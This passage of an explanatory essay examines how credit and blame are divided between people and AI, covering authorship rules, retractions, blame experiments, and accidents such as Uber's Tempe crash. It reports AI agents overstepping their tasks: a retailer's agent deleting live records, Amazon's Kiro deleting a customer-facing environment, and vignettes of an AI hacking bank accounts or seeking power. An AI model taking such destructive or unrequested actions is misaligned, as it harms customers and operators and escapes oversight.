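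About a dozen new disputes arise each year, and roughly half go to formal adjudication. Partin and Hosseini report that about 75% of reported conflicts end within a few months. They believe that CRediT helps because the parties have to describe their work in the same terms, often for the first time. This is plausible, but it is based on the experience of the people who run the procedure. Partin and Hosseini have not compared disputes with and without the spreadsheets, though they suggest doing so.

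Some researchers in these disputes want a numerical score. Partin and Hosseini think this is unworkable because the value of a contribution depends on its context. Collecting data may take months, while the right idea may take an afternoon but depend on decades of experience. Someone with six roles has not necessarily done more than someone with one. Partin and Hosseini call the NIH's spreadsheets semi-quantitative, and a reasonable person has to weigh the results, much as the guild's arbiters do.

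They also admit that it is often impossible to tell from CRediT who was responsible for the integrity of the whole work. There are no agreed norms for assigning Supervision, the role that sounds right for this, so research groups use it differently. In its own authorship policy, the NIH asks authors to take responsibility for the research, "particularly your contribution to it", which is weaker than what Rennie, Yank and Emanuel wanted from a guarantor.

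### Who suffers after a retraction

A retraction is a journal's formal withdrawal of a paper, usually because of a serious error or misconduct. If blame followed contribution, a retraction would harm only the people who did the faulty work or should have checked it.

In *Costly Collaborations* (2016), Philippe Mongeon and Vincent Larivière examined 1,123 co-authors of 293 retracted biomedical papers, comparing their publications, citations and collaborations in the five years before and after the retraction. The co-authors' careers suffered, and fraud did more harm than error. First authors suffered most, followed by last authors and then those in the middle of the list.

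This pattern partly fits the idea that blame follows contribution. In biomedical research, the first author usually does the most work and the last author usually leads the project. But author order is only a rough guide to fault. If Ana were first author of the drug trial and Ben were in the middle, readers who judged by position would suspect the wrong person. First authors are also typically students or other trainees, so the heaviest losses probably fall on people with the least power over how a laboratory works.

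Ginger Jin, Benjamin Jones, Susan Lu and Brian Uzzi found a clearer difference by status in *The Reverse Matthew Effect* (2019). For each retracted paper, they compared citations to its co-authors' earlier work with citations to similar papers by other people. Eminent co-authors lost few citations to their earlier work, while less eminent co-authors lost many more, especially if someone eminent had also been on the team.

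The title refers to the Matthew effect, the sociologist Robert Merton's name for the tendency of famous scientists to get more than their share of credit for joint work. They also seem to get less than their share of blame. Jin and colleagues offer a possible explanation that doesn't assume readers are biased toward fame. Readers already have so much evidence that a famous scientist is reliable that a single retraction barely changes their opinion. They know little about the junior colleague, so they suspect the colleague instead. This may be a sensible way to guess, but it is hard on a little-known colleague who is innocent.

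A contribution statement ought to help that person most. Chloe could point out that she only analysed numbers Ben had given her. But neither study compared papers with and without contribution statements, and the retractions they examined came too early for CRediT to have made a difference. For the statement to help, readers would also have to look it up and believe it, even if a senior colleague had written it. There is good evidence that retractions harm people unequally, but none in these studies that publishing contributions makes the harm fairer.

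### Why journals refuse AI authors

ICMJE tells journals not to accept chatbots as authors because a chatbot cannot be responsible for the accuracy, integrity and originality of a paper. Even a system that designed the study and wrote every word would fail ICMJE's fourth authorship criterion, because it could not agree to be accountable.

ICMJE concludes that humans are responsible for whatever they submit, including anything AI produced. This rule closes any responsibility gap, as developers' terms do for coding agents. Its fairness depends on whether the humans can check the output. ICMJE tells them to review and edit it carefully, because AI can produce convincing text that is wrong, incomplete or biased. They must also make sure it contains no plagiarism and cites its sources properly.

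ICMJE's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing*, a section added in January 2026, extends the duty of disclosure to editors and reviewers, so anyone who uses AI on a paper should disclose which tool they used and for what. Authors should report AI help with writing in the acknowledgments, and AI help with data collection, analysis or figures in the methods section. Reviewers and editors should not upload a manuscript to an AI system that might not keep it confidential, unless the authors give permission.

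Few authors seem to comply with such rules. *How Often Researchers Disclose Use of AI in Their Papers* (2026) summarises two studies of submissions to the *JAMA* and *BMJ* families of medical journals, in which between 3.3% and 5.7% of authors disclosed using AI to prepare their manuscripts. The share who used it is probably higher. Among those who disclosed AI use to the JAMA journals, the most common purpose, at 68%, was to correct or improve the language.

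Confusion may explain some of the silence about AI use. MedBound Times' *No AI Authors, No Fake Citations* describes publishers' policies as contradictory, with one journal demanding every prompt and software version while another only asks authors to be honest. Researchers may also fear that if they disclose AI use, they will lose credit but still take all the blame, an asymmetry psychologists have tested in experiments. This fear has some basis, since ICMJE's rules hold authors who disclose AI use just as responsible for the result.

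### A proof whose main ideas came from AI

The rules assume that AI assists people who have the ideas. In November 2026, the computer scientists Khanna, Putterman and Song published *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree*, in which AI had the ideas and people assisted. The paper solved a problem that had been open for decades. A minimum spanning tree is the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network, where the weight might be the length of cable between towns. Their method always finds it in time proportional to the number of possible links. The fastest earlier methods were either very slightly slower or relied on random choices.

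In the blog post *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, computer scientist Aaronson (2026) quotes three authors' account of how they produced a proof. The main ideas were "entirely generated by AI" (OpenAI's model 6.2 Astra) "with minimal human intellectual intervention". The three authors then carefully verified the proof, simplified it and clarified it.

In CRediT's terms, the model did most of the conceptualization and the humans did the validation and much of the writing. ICMJE's criteria, which apply to medicine, would fit this case poorly because they are based on the assumption that the same people contribute the substance and agree to answer for it. Here the model, which contributed most of the substance, could not answer for it, and the humans who could had contributed few of the ideas.

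The human authors still did most of what Rennie, Yank and Emanuel expected of guarantors by double-checking the whole work and putting their names to it. A proof suits this arrangement well because everything needed to check it should be on the page, whereas Ana could not have discovered Ben's fraud by reading their paper, however carefully.

Before the end of the month, Zadeh (2026), in *Lowerbound for Minimum Spanning Tree*, had built on the result to narrow the range of how many comparisons between links such a method needs. Zadeh attributes the earlier result to Khanna, Putterman and Song and lists it under their surnames in a table of methods going back to 1926. The table does not mention the AI's part. This is normal citation practice, but it means that later papers may repeat the human names without the disclosure. Someone who read only Zadeh's table would credit the three authors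 with ideas that they have said were not theirs, but would still know whom to ask about a mistake in the proof.

Disclosures also vary in detail. Zadeh acknowledges using OpenAI's ChatGPT and Codex to develop the arguments, prepare supporting calculations and draft the text. *Tight Bounds for (1+ε)-Approximation for Minimum Spanning Trees in Doubling Metrics* (2026), a paper on a related problem, is more precise. Its authors say that ChatGPT helped to develop the proofs of two theorems and refine the running-time analysis of a third, and that they verified everything and take full responsibility. This is close to a contribution statement for the tool, with the authors guaranteeing the result. Sceptical readers can see which proofs to examine first, and the authors cannot blame the tool for errors.

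### Asking authors to explain their work

Such a guarantee is worth little if the people who give it do not understand the paper. The programme committee of STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, worries about this. Its *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) says that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them.

The committee has adopted experimental rules for the 2027 conference. Each researcher may submit at most five papers, and submissions are public and carry their authors' names. Every paper needs a video in which one of its authors explains the work. Authors and reviewers may use AI. The rules therefore require someone who can explain the paper, regardless of how much of it a person wrote.

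A video is better evidence of understanding than a signature, but it is far from conclusive. An author could rehearse an explanation that AI had written, and would face no questions while recording it. An author can also explain a proof clearly without noticing an error in it. Since only one author has to appear, the others may understand much less. Putting names on public submissions may do as much good, because researchers who submit work they cannot defend risk embarrassment in front of their colleagues.

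The retailer could easily borrow the idea. Its stored approvals showed that two reviewers had clicked a button, but not what either had understood. If the company had required one of them to write a sentence on which records the agent would delete and why nobody needed them, it would have had some evidence of a real check. The reviewer might also have noticed that the records were live. But writing the sentence would have taken time, and the managers who had set the speed target would have had to allow it.

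## How do people divide credit and blame between a human and a machine?

Guilds and journals divide credit by written rules, but most people who hear about a failure at work judge it by intuition. Psychologists have tested how people make these judgments when AI is involved. In a typical experiment, participants read a vignette, a short invented story in which a person and an AI cause harm together, and then rate how responsible each is. The results look contradictory, because participants blame the human more in some experiments and the AI more in others.

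### A mistake that nobody can trace

Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, looked at mistakes that could have been either party's fault. In four studies, 1,801 participants read about a team of two that processes loan applications at a bank. Some read that both members were human, and others that one was an AI system. An internal audit then traced a mistake to the team, but not to either member. Participants divided the responsibility between the two by moving a slider from 0 to 100. In some versions they imagined being on the team, and in others they judged another employee.

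| Mistake | Person judged | Share with a human teammate | Share with an AI teammate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminatory lending (study 1) | Oneself | 40.8 | 47.8 |
| Falsified financial information (study 2) | Another employee | 51.4 | 64.6 |
| Wrong file numbers (study 2) | Another employee | 53.8 | 65.0 |
| Loans that clients could not afford (study 3) | Oneself | 48.5 | 58.9 |
| Discriminatory lending (study 4) | Another employee | 55.1 | 64.1 |
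| Discriminatory lending (study 4) | Oneself | 45.3 | 55.6 |

The person's share of the responsibility was 7 to 13 points higher when the teammate was an AI rather than a human. It made little difference whether the team had falsified records or just mixed up some file numbers. People were somewhat easier on themselves than on others, but they also accepted more responsibility when they imagined working with an AI. In the first study, they still gave the AI slightly more than half of the responsibility, though less than they gave a human colleague.

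Nyilasy and colleagues attribute this to perceived autonomy, or how free each team member seems to act on their own judgement. An AI seems to work within limits that other people have set, so the human looks like the one who could have questioned or overruled it. In the second study, participants also divided 100 points of autonomy between the two members, giving the human about 53 when the teammate was human and about 71 when it was an AI. This difference statistically accounted for 5.3 points of an average effect of 12.2.

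More than half of the effect therefore has some other source. The researchers found no support for two other explanations. Working with an AI did not threaten participants' sense of their own worth. Participants did think that an AI had much less of a mind than a colleague, but this did not predict how they divided the responsibility. The evidence for autonomy also has a weakness. Participants rated autonomy after dividing the responsibility, so some may have chosen ratings that justified the answer they had just given.

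The slider also makes the result harder to interpret. Any responsibility that participants didn't assign to the AI went automatically to the human, so they may have thought the AI a poor target for blame without thinking worse of the person. They couldn't blame the bank's managers or the company that built the system. Nyilasy and colleagues regard an even split as the right answer because the story gave no reason to suspect either member. But if AI systems cannot be morally responsible, as Porter and colleagues hold, an even split assigns half the responsibility to a system that cannot be responsible.

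The researchers did not preregister the four studies, meaning they did not publish their hypotheses and planned analyses beforehand. All four concern imaginary bank loans and measure what people say rather than whom they would discipline or sue. The first study's result is statistically weak, but the other three found clearer differences in the same direction, so a fluke is unlikely, at least for stories like these.

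### When the AI chooses the means

People judge differently when they know who did what. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five experiments with British and American participants. Participants rated each party separately from 0 to 100, so blaming one did not automatically excuse the other.

In the first experiment, 50 people read about a user who asks an AI to make money. The AI does so by hacking into bank accounts. Participants rated the AI at 80.4 and the user at 42.2 as causes of the losses. The blame ratings were similar, at 78.4 for the AI and 45 for the user.

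The second experiment, with about 160 people, varied how much the AI decided for itself. When the user told it to hack the accounts, participants blamed the user far more, at 87 against 47 for the AI. When the user asked only for money and the AI chose the hacking, they blamed the AI more, at 74 against 50 for the user. In a third version, the AI also chose the goal, because it had started to seek power and wanted money for that. The ratings hardly changed, at 73 for the AI and 49 for the user.

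The person who specified the means took most of the blame, but an AI that chose its own goal received no more blame than one that chose only the means. The user in the third version still received 49 points despite asking for nothing harmful, so people seem to hold users partly to blame just for starting something.

Carro and Lagnado then swapped the roles, so that an AI gave the instruction and a human did the hacking. The table compares the average blame assigned to a human and an AI in the same role.

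| Role | Human | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Told the other party to hack accounts | 87 | 57 |
| Hacked accounts as instructed | 87 | 47 |
| Asked the other party only for money | 50 | 26 |
| Chose to hack accounts after a request for money | 94 | 74 |

The human received at least 20 points more in every role. Carro and Lagnado again suggest autonomy as the reason. A person ordered to commit a crime can refuse, so obeying looks like a choice, whereas an AI that obeys looks like a tool. The comparison is imperfect because different groups of participants judged the original and swapped stories, and because a person who robs banks at a chatbot's suggestion is a stranger character than a chatbot that follows orders.

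Real cases involve more than a user and an AI. In the fourth experiment, Carro and Lagnado added the company that had developed the system. In one version, the company knew from its own tests that the AI could attack banks but released it anyway to beat its competitors. In the other, the company had skipped the tests. Participants rated the company as a major cause to about the same degree in both versions.

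Adding the developer hardly changed the AI's blame ratings but lowered the user's, especially when the user had asked only for money. The user's ratings fell even though the user now also left the AI unsupervised. Blame seems to have moved to the developer from the user rather than from the AI. An account of an accident that mentions only the operator and the AI may therefore make the operator look worse than a complete account would.

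The last experiment split the AI into a language model that planned the hacking and an agentic tool that carried it out. When the user had asked only for money, blame for the user fell to 28, from 50 in the earlier version with a single AI, even though the user had done exactly the same thing in both. Carro and Lagnado think participants spread responsibility over however many parties the story contains. If so, a company could change how much blame its staff receive by describing its software in more or less detail.

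### Why the experiments seem to disagree

A third group of researchers found no difference in how people blame humans and machines. In *Who's to Blame?*, Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025) ran three studies with 628 participants. In their vignettes about automated driving, medicine and military decisions, a human and a machine acted independently. Participants put more blame on whichever had broken a norm, such as a rule or an accepted standard of conduct. In the third study, blaming one party more also meant blaming the other less.

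What participants knew explains much of the disagreement. When only one party has clearly done wrong, people mostly blame that party. Carro and Lagnado's first result agrees with Meier and colleagues' because the AI that chose to hack accounts had broken a norm and the user who asked for money had not. In the bank studies, nobody knew who had broken the norm, so participants had to rely on assumptions about who was in charge.

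When both the human and the machine had done wrong, Carro and Lagnado's participants blamed the human more. Awad and colleagues (2020) had earlier found a similar result for cars that a human and a machine drove together. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Semi-Autonomous Cars*, almost 5,000 people took part, and they blamed the human driver more when both had made mistakes. Other driving studies found that people blamed the machine more. The driving experiments are mainly of historical interest here, because a car that shares the steering is quite unlike an agent that plans its own work.

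However, norms do not fully explain how people divide blame. When a human and an AI each chose to hack accounts after the same request, they broke the same norm, but the human received 94 points and the AI 74. Meier and colleagues conclude that people hold machines to human standards when they see them as autonomous. Perhaps Carro and Lagnado's participants did not see the AI as fully autonomous, even when it chose the crime.

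The way researchers ask the question also matters. Joo (2024), in *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, found that people blame an AI more if they perceive it as having a human-like mind. According to Scimex's summary of the research, *We're more likely to blame AI for moral misdeeds*, these people also blamed the company less when they had to divide blame between the parties, but not when they rated each party separately. A slider like Nyilasy and colleagues' may therefore show a transfer of blame where separate ratings would show none.

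Averages can also hide disagreement between participants. *Blaming Humans and Machines* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2023) reports three studies with 1,153 people, in which blame for an AI depended mainly on whether people thought it made sense to blame one. People who thought so blamed the AI as much as they blamed the humans, while the others did not blame it. Learning that the AI had made an openly discriminatory decision raised blame for its designers and users but not for the AI. The bank studies show signs of a similar split, since answers in the first three varied 1.4 to 2.1 times as widely when the teammate was an AI as when it was a human. An average share of 65 for the human may therefore combine answers from people who divided responsibility evenly and people who gave the human nearly all of it.

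### Why using AI may cost people credit but not blame

People who use AI may also get less credit when things go well. Porsdam Mann, Earp and colleagues (2023) argue in *Generative AI entails a credit-blame asymmetry* that this is often fair, because deserving credit for something good takes some effort, talent or sacrifice, while carelessness is enough to deserve blame for something bad.

Suppose someone publishes an article that a chatbot wrote in ten seconds. If the article is useful, the person's lack of work is a reason to give them little credit. But if it is full of dangerous errors, the lack of work is no excuse and may make matters worse, because they still had a duty to check the article.

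Porsdam Mann and colleagues expect this to produce "achievement gaps", which are good results that no worker can claim as an achievement. As AI takes over skilled tasks, more people may have jobs like those of the retailer's reviewers, who supervise AI and answer for the failures but have fewer chances to excel.

The same group later tested the idea in *Credit and blame for AI–generated content* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024), surveying 1,802 people in Britain, the United States, China and Singapore. Participants read about Robin, who skimmed a blog post and then published it. Robin had written the post without AI, or produced it with either a standard language model or a personalised one trained on Robin's earlier writing. The post turned out to be either very helpful or full of harmful disinformation. Participants rated how much credit or blame Robin deserved, from 0 to 100.

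In every version, including the one where Robin used no AI, people blamed Robin more for the harmful post than they credited Robin for the helpful one, so the difference cannot be an effect of the technology. Earp and colleagues also warn that credit and blame ratings may not be comparable. How each rating changed when Robin used AI is more informative. In the table, an asterisk marks a statistically significant change.

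| Country | Credit, standard model | Credit, personalised model | Blame, standard model | Blame, personalised model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | −18.5* | −4.2 | +11.4* | +13.2* |
| United States | −24.7* | −7.2 | +5.5 | +2.7 |
| China | −11.8* | −6.7 | −3.1 | +2.2 |

The standard model reduced Robin's credit by 12 to 25 points in three of the four countries. Singapore is excluded because a programming error spoiled the version without AI. The model did not significantly reduce Robin's blame in any of the three countries, and it increased the blame in Britain. One American participant explained, "If you publish it under your name, it's your responsibility."

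This supports the asymmetry, at least for careless users. In every version, Robin only skimmed the post, which gave participants a reason to assign blame no matter how it was written. Someone who had checked an AI's work thoroughly and missed one subtle error might get more sympathy, but Earp and colleagues did not test that. They also collected their data in mid-2023, when ChatGPT was less than a year old, and opinions about such tools may have changed.

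Disclosing AI use could greatly reduce the credit an author receives. An American in Robin's position who admitted to using a standard model could expect their credit rating to fall by about a quarter of the scale, with no reduction in blame. The public is also stricter than the writers' guild, whose rules do not reduce a screenwriter's credit for working from an AI draft.

Some of the lost credit may go to the machine. Longin, Bahrami and Deroy (2023) compared drivers who used an AI warning system with drivers who used a purely mechanical one. The participants, 940 of them according to Neuroscience News' *Who's to Blame?*, described both systems as mere tools but assigned some responsibility only to the AI. They also gave the AI more credit for preventing an accident than blame for failing to prevent one. If this pattern holds in offices, the human loses more credit to the AI after a success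 than blame after a failure.

### Whether a personalised model restores credit

Training the model on Robin's own writing recovered most of the credit Robin lost by using AI. Robin received 14 points more credit with the personalised model than with the standard one in Britain, and about 18 points more in both the United States and Singapore. In China the gain was only 5 points and not statistically significant. Personalisation may not restore credit completely, because Robin still received between 4 and 7 points less than with no AI in all three countries with data, although these differences were not statistically significant.

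The personalised model did not protect Robin from blame. Chinese participants blamed Robin slightly more for using it than for using the standard one, but this difference was no longer significant after the researchers controlled for people's experience of AI and attitudes to technology. Some people may have assumed that if a model trained on Robin's writing produced disinformation, Robin's writing must have contained some.

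A later paper, *Personalizing AI Art Boosts Credit, Not Beauty*, found a similar effect in art. In two studies, 774 British participants judged identical paintings that researchers described as made by hand, by a standard image generator, or by one personalised to the artist. Participants gave the artist more credit when the generator was personalised, and were more willing to regard the artist as the author and as having commercial rights in the picture.

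The artist may not deserve this extra credit. In *What Makes Creation Human?*, Cao (2026) argues that authorship depends on whether a person's reasons shape the work as it develops. A system may record that an artist used to like blue, but not why blue would suit this picture. By this standard, a personalised model adds nothing to the artist's present contribution and could reduce it by steering the artist back towards old habits.

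Robin's case supports Cao's objection. Robin did no more work on the day with the personalised model than with the standard one, so the extra credit must be for the earlier writing. It seems reasonable to give Robin something for the effort that writing took, much as screenwriters receive residuals when a studio reuses their work. But the earlier writing is a poor reason to think Robin made any of the decisions in the new post.

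### People judging their own work with AI

Robin is fictional, and people may be less fair when their own success or failure is at stake. In *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance* (Ren, 2026), 342 Chinese undergraduates answered 24 questions on reasoning, data and the credibility of information. A third worked alone, and the rest could consult ChatGPT, whose final recommendation was right about two thirds of the time. After learning whether each answer was correct, students rated how far the result was due to their ability, their effort, the AI's advice and the difficulty of the task.

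Students who used ChatGPT tended to credit their own ability and effort for right answers and to blame the AI or the task for wrong ones. They were partly responsible for the wrong answers, because those who used ChatGPT freely accepted 62% of its incorrect recommendations. Another group had to answer three questions before finalising each answer, including what their own reason for it was and what would make them reject the AI's recommendation. This group accepted only 40% of the incorrect recommendations, and their tendency to take credit and shift blame was half as strong.

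This seems to contradict the bank studies, in which people accepted more responsibility when they worked with an AI. But Ren did not compare ChatGPT with a human partner, so the students might have blamed a classmate even more. They also knew what ChatGPT had recommended and whether it was right, whereas the bank employees did not know who had made the mistake. The tendency was also small, averaging 0.42 on ratings from 1 to 7, and it combined blame for the AI with blame for the task. Even so, it is a reason to be careful about assuming that people who accept responsibility for an imaginary failure would do the same after a real one.

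### What moves blame towards the human

In these experiments, people blame the human more when nobody can tell who made the mistake, when the machine seems to have little autonomy, and when the human specified the harmful method. In the retailer's case, these conditions can apply differently to people in the same workflow.

The engineer asked the agent only to remove unused storage, and the agent chose to delete live records. This case resembles that of the user who asked for money, so people would probably blame the agent more than the engineer. If the engineer had named the records to delete, most of the blame would have moved to the engineer.

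The reviewers are harder to classify, because they approved harmful means that the agent had proposed. The closest evidence comes from *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution in a human–AI legal decision* (Liu and Li, 2026), in which 300 adults in China each received one of three stories about a legal recommendation that went wrong because it gave too little weight to mitigating information. In the first story, the AI only found and organised documents. In the second, it made a recommendation that a human reviewer could inspect and change. In the third, it did most of the analysis, and the reviewer mainly looked for obvious procedural errors before confirming the result.

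On a scale from 1 to 7, the reviewer's responsibility rating fell from 5.6 in the first story to 4.4 in the second and 3.9 in the third, while the AI's rose from 2.0 to 3.2 and then 4.8. People therefore seem to hold a reviewer less responsible when the role is mostly a formality, but still partly responsible. Liu and Li caution that the AI's abilities, the reviewer's authority and the chances to intervene all changed together across the stories, so the experiment cannot show which of these mattered.

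*The existence of manual mode increases human blame for AI mistakes* (Arnestad, Meyers and colleagues, 2024) gives some evidence that people blame a human more if the machine has a setting that lets the human take over, even when the human had no time or ability to use it. An approval button might have the same effect. The retailer's reviewers could have refused, so some blame would be fair, but people might blame them just as much if the request had given them no way to know that the records were live.

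People's beliefs about the technology also affect how they assign blame. Gonzalez, Amo and Smith (2026), in *Who Is Responsible When Human-AI Collaboration Fails?*, found that those who believed automation to be perfect blamed a human analyst less and the AI more. As agents become more capable and people come to see them as more autonomous, people may blame operators less. It is uncertain whether they would then blame the developer or deployer more, because they can also blame the AI itself.

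People don't always punish someone more when they hold that person more responsible. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025), participants received points worth real money and could punish people who had acted selfishly on advice. They considered those who had followed an AI more responsible than those who had followed a human, but punished both groups equally. Moral blame also differs from financial responsibility, according to *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a study of mock jurors.

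Of the three conditions, ambiguity is the easiest for a company to change. If the retailer's records show what the engineer requested, what the agent proposed and what the reviewers could see, people can judge each of them by what they did. Without such records, the case is more like the bank studies, in which the human took a larger share even though nobody had shown that they did anything wrong.

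## When do the people nearest the system take blame that belongs elsewhere?

In the survey experiments, people blamed the human more when nobody knew who had made the mistake. After a real accident, investigators often find out who made it, but the blame can still fall on the person nearest the machine. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, named this pattern after the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, a person who had little control takes the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

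Elish argues that operators take misplaced blame because automation takes over control while rules and public expectations still treat them as the ones in charge. US aviation regulations make the pilot in command directly responsible for operating the aircraft, even as autopilots handle more of the flight, and courts have consistently upheld this. Elish does not oppose automation and acknowledges that it has made flying much safer.

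### Three Mile Island

In March 1979, more than a third of a reactor's core melted at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The accident began when maintenance workers clearing a clogged pipe stopped, by mistake, the flow of water that carried heat away from the reactor's cooling system. The reactor shut down automatically, as designed. But a relief valve then stuck open and let cooling water drain out, and someone had left the valves on a backup water supply closed after a test two days earlier. The operators thought there was too much water in the system, so they switched off the remaining emergency pumps.

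In a headline two weeks later, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident mainly on human error. A presidential commission criticised the plant's management but also wrote that the accident would have been a minor incident "except for human failures".

Elish agrees that the operators made things worse, but other people had made their mistakes likely. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level the operators needed, so they had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full throughout. The pipe had also been causing trouble for weeks, and managers had chosen not to shut down the reactor to fix it. To save time and money, they had told workers to test the valves in a way that cut corners.

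### Air France 447

The pilots of Air France Flight 447 had more control. In 2009, on the way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, ice blocked the plane's airspeed sensors. The autopilot could not work without them, so it handed control to the crew. One of the junior pilots pulled the nose up until the plane stalled, which means its wings no longer produced enough lift. Pilots recover from a stall by pointing the nose down, but the crew did not do so for long enough. The plane hit the Atlantic 4 minutes and 20 seconds after the sensors froze, killing all 228 people on board.

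Elish accepts that the pilots should have had enough knowledge and time to recover. However, the two junior pilots had spent most of their flying hours monitoring Airbus computers rather than flying by hand, and skills fade without practice. Cockpit signals were also misleading. When the nose was extremely high, the computer rejected the reading as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the reading became valid again and the warning came back. Neither pilot could feel the other's control inputs, and for a time one pushed forward while the other pulled back.

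The French investigators listed the aircraft's feedback and the crew's training among the causes. American news reports focused on the pilots' confusion. They gave less attention to the fact that Airbus knew its sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, though not yet on this plane.

Certification helps shift blame onto pilots. Regulators consider an autopilot to be working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. If it does so and the pilot then fails, only the pilot can have failed by that standard.

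Operators do not always take the blame. In the 1980s, the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents while its display indicated that it had delivered no dose. Blame went to the manufacturer. Elish points out that the technicians could not have known about the fault and that the machine had plainly failed to do what its designers intended. The accidents also became public nearly two years after the first overdose, by which time investigators had traced the error to the software.

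Elish chose these cases to illustrate the idea, so they cannot show how often operators take undue blame. But the comparison suggests that operators are most at risk soon after a widely reported accident in which the machine did what its designers had specified.

### The Uber test car in Tempe

On March 18, 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, was supposed to watch the road and take over in an emergency.

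The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, found in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* that the software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. It kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object, and with each change it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not determine that she was crossing. Uber had not designed it to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

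The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to delay braking for one second in such cases, to avoid violent stops after false alarms, and it gave Vasquez no alert during that second. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking because the two radar systems might have interfered with each other.

Vasquez was looking down. Her phone was streaming a television show, and she had looked towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. Her lawyers later said she had been reading work messages on a second phone. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond in time to prevent the crash.

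Vasquez therefore had more control than the people in Elish's other cases. But Uber had made her lapse more likely. A few months earlier, it had reduced the crew of each car from two people to one. It filmed its drivers, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings. Even so, they had caught 18 drivers breaking the phone rule in less than a year, so Uber knew about the hazard. The NTSB added that research consistently finds humans "very poor" at monitoring automation for failures, especially when it rarely fails.

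The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of drivers and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, along with Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. Its chair, Robert Sumwalt, blamed the company more forcefully, calling the collision "the last link in a long chain" of decisions by an organisation that had not put safety first, according to Engadget's *NTSB blames Uber’s 'inadequate safety culture' for self-driving fatality* (2019).

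Only Vasquez, the backup driver, faced criminal charges. Polk (2019), a county attorney who reviewed the evidence, wrote in a one-page letter that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber, but gave no reasons. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation (LAist, *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment*). Uber had reportedly settled a lawsuit with Herzberg's family soon after the crash (FreightWaves, *Uber's "inadequate safety culture" contributed to fatal crash*).

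Vasquez deserved some blame, but it is harder to defend her being the only one with a criminal record. When Uber later simulated the crash with software from September 2018, the car braked in time. Uber might not have been able to write that software before the crash in March, but it could have kept the second crew member, and its supervisors could have watched the recordings.

### Four questions to ask before blaming someone

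In each of these cases, whether the blame was fair depends on what the person could have done. That can be broken into four questions:

- **Information:** Could they tell that something was going wrong?
- **Time:** Could they have responded before the harm happened?
- **Authority:** Could they have stopped the system or refused to go on?
- **Skill:** Did they know how to, and had they had enough practice?

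| Person | Information | Time | Authority | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island operators | Misleading | Hours | Limited | Unclear |
| Air France pilots | Available but confusing | About four minutes | Yes | Little practice at flying by hand |
| Uber safety driver | Yes, if she had watched the road | Two to four seconds | Yes | Yes, her training covered jaywalkers |
| The retailer's reviewers | Depends on what the request showed | As little as a minute, under a speed target | Yes | Presumably |

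When the answer is no, there is usually someone else to question. If the retailer's reviewers had too little time, the managers who set the speed target should explain why. If the request did not show that the records were live, whoever designed the approval screen should explain why that information was left out.

People can also deprive themselves of one of these conditions. Vasquez had no information in the last few seconds because she had looked away, so the questions also need to cover the minutes before the emergency. Someone who had all four conditions may not be the only one to blame, since an executive or a designer may have had all four too, with weeks to act rather than seconds.

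### The Amazon Kiro outage

Amazon Web Services (AWS) makes and uses a coding agent called Kiro. In February 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that Kiro had been involved in a 13-hour outage in December 2025. Four people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that engineers had let Kiro change a system that customers used, and that Kiro had decided to "delete and recreate the environment". The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* adds from the report that AWS treated its AI tools as extensions of their operators and gave them the same permissions. The engineers also did not need a second person's approval, which AWS would normally have required. A senior AWS employee called this outage and another one "small but entirely foreseeable".

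Amazon replied in a blog post that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change. The outage had affected only Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending, in one of 39 regions, and no customer had asked about it. Amazon also told the *Financial Times* that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected" and that Kiro asks for authorisation by default before it acts.

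The two sides still disagree about the other outage. Amazon's post called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". A spokesperson later told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere in Amazon.

Both accounts of the December outage can be true. Kiro chose to delete the environment, and the misconfigured permissions allowed it to. The outage needed both, so each is a cause under the NESS test. Amazon is right that a person with those permissions could have done the same damage, but a person asked to make the same changes might not have chosen to delete everything. Amazon's argument therefore doesn't show that the AI played no part.

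The term "user error" also doesn't identify which user made the error. The engineer who ran Kiro may not have configured the permissions or known how broad they were. Other people at Amazon presumably decided that agents should have the same permissions as their operators, and that such changes could go ahead without a second approval. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to production systems, the live systems that customers depend on. This doesn't prove that Amazon was negligent to do without it before, but adding that safeguard was the company's responsibility, not the engineer's.

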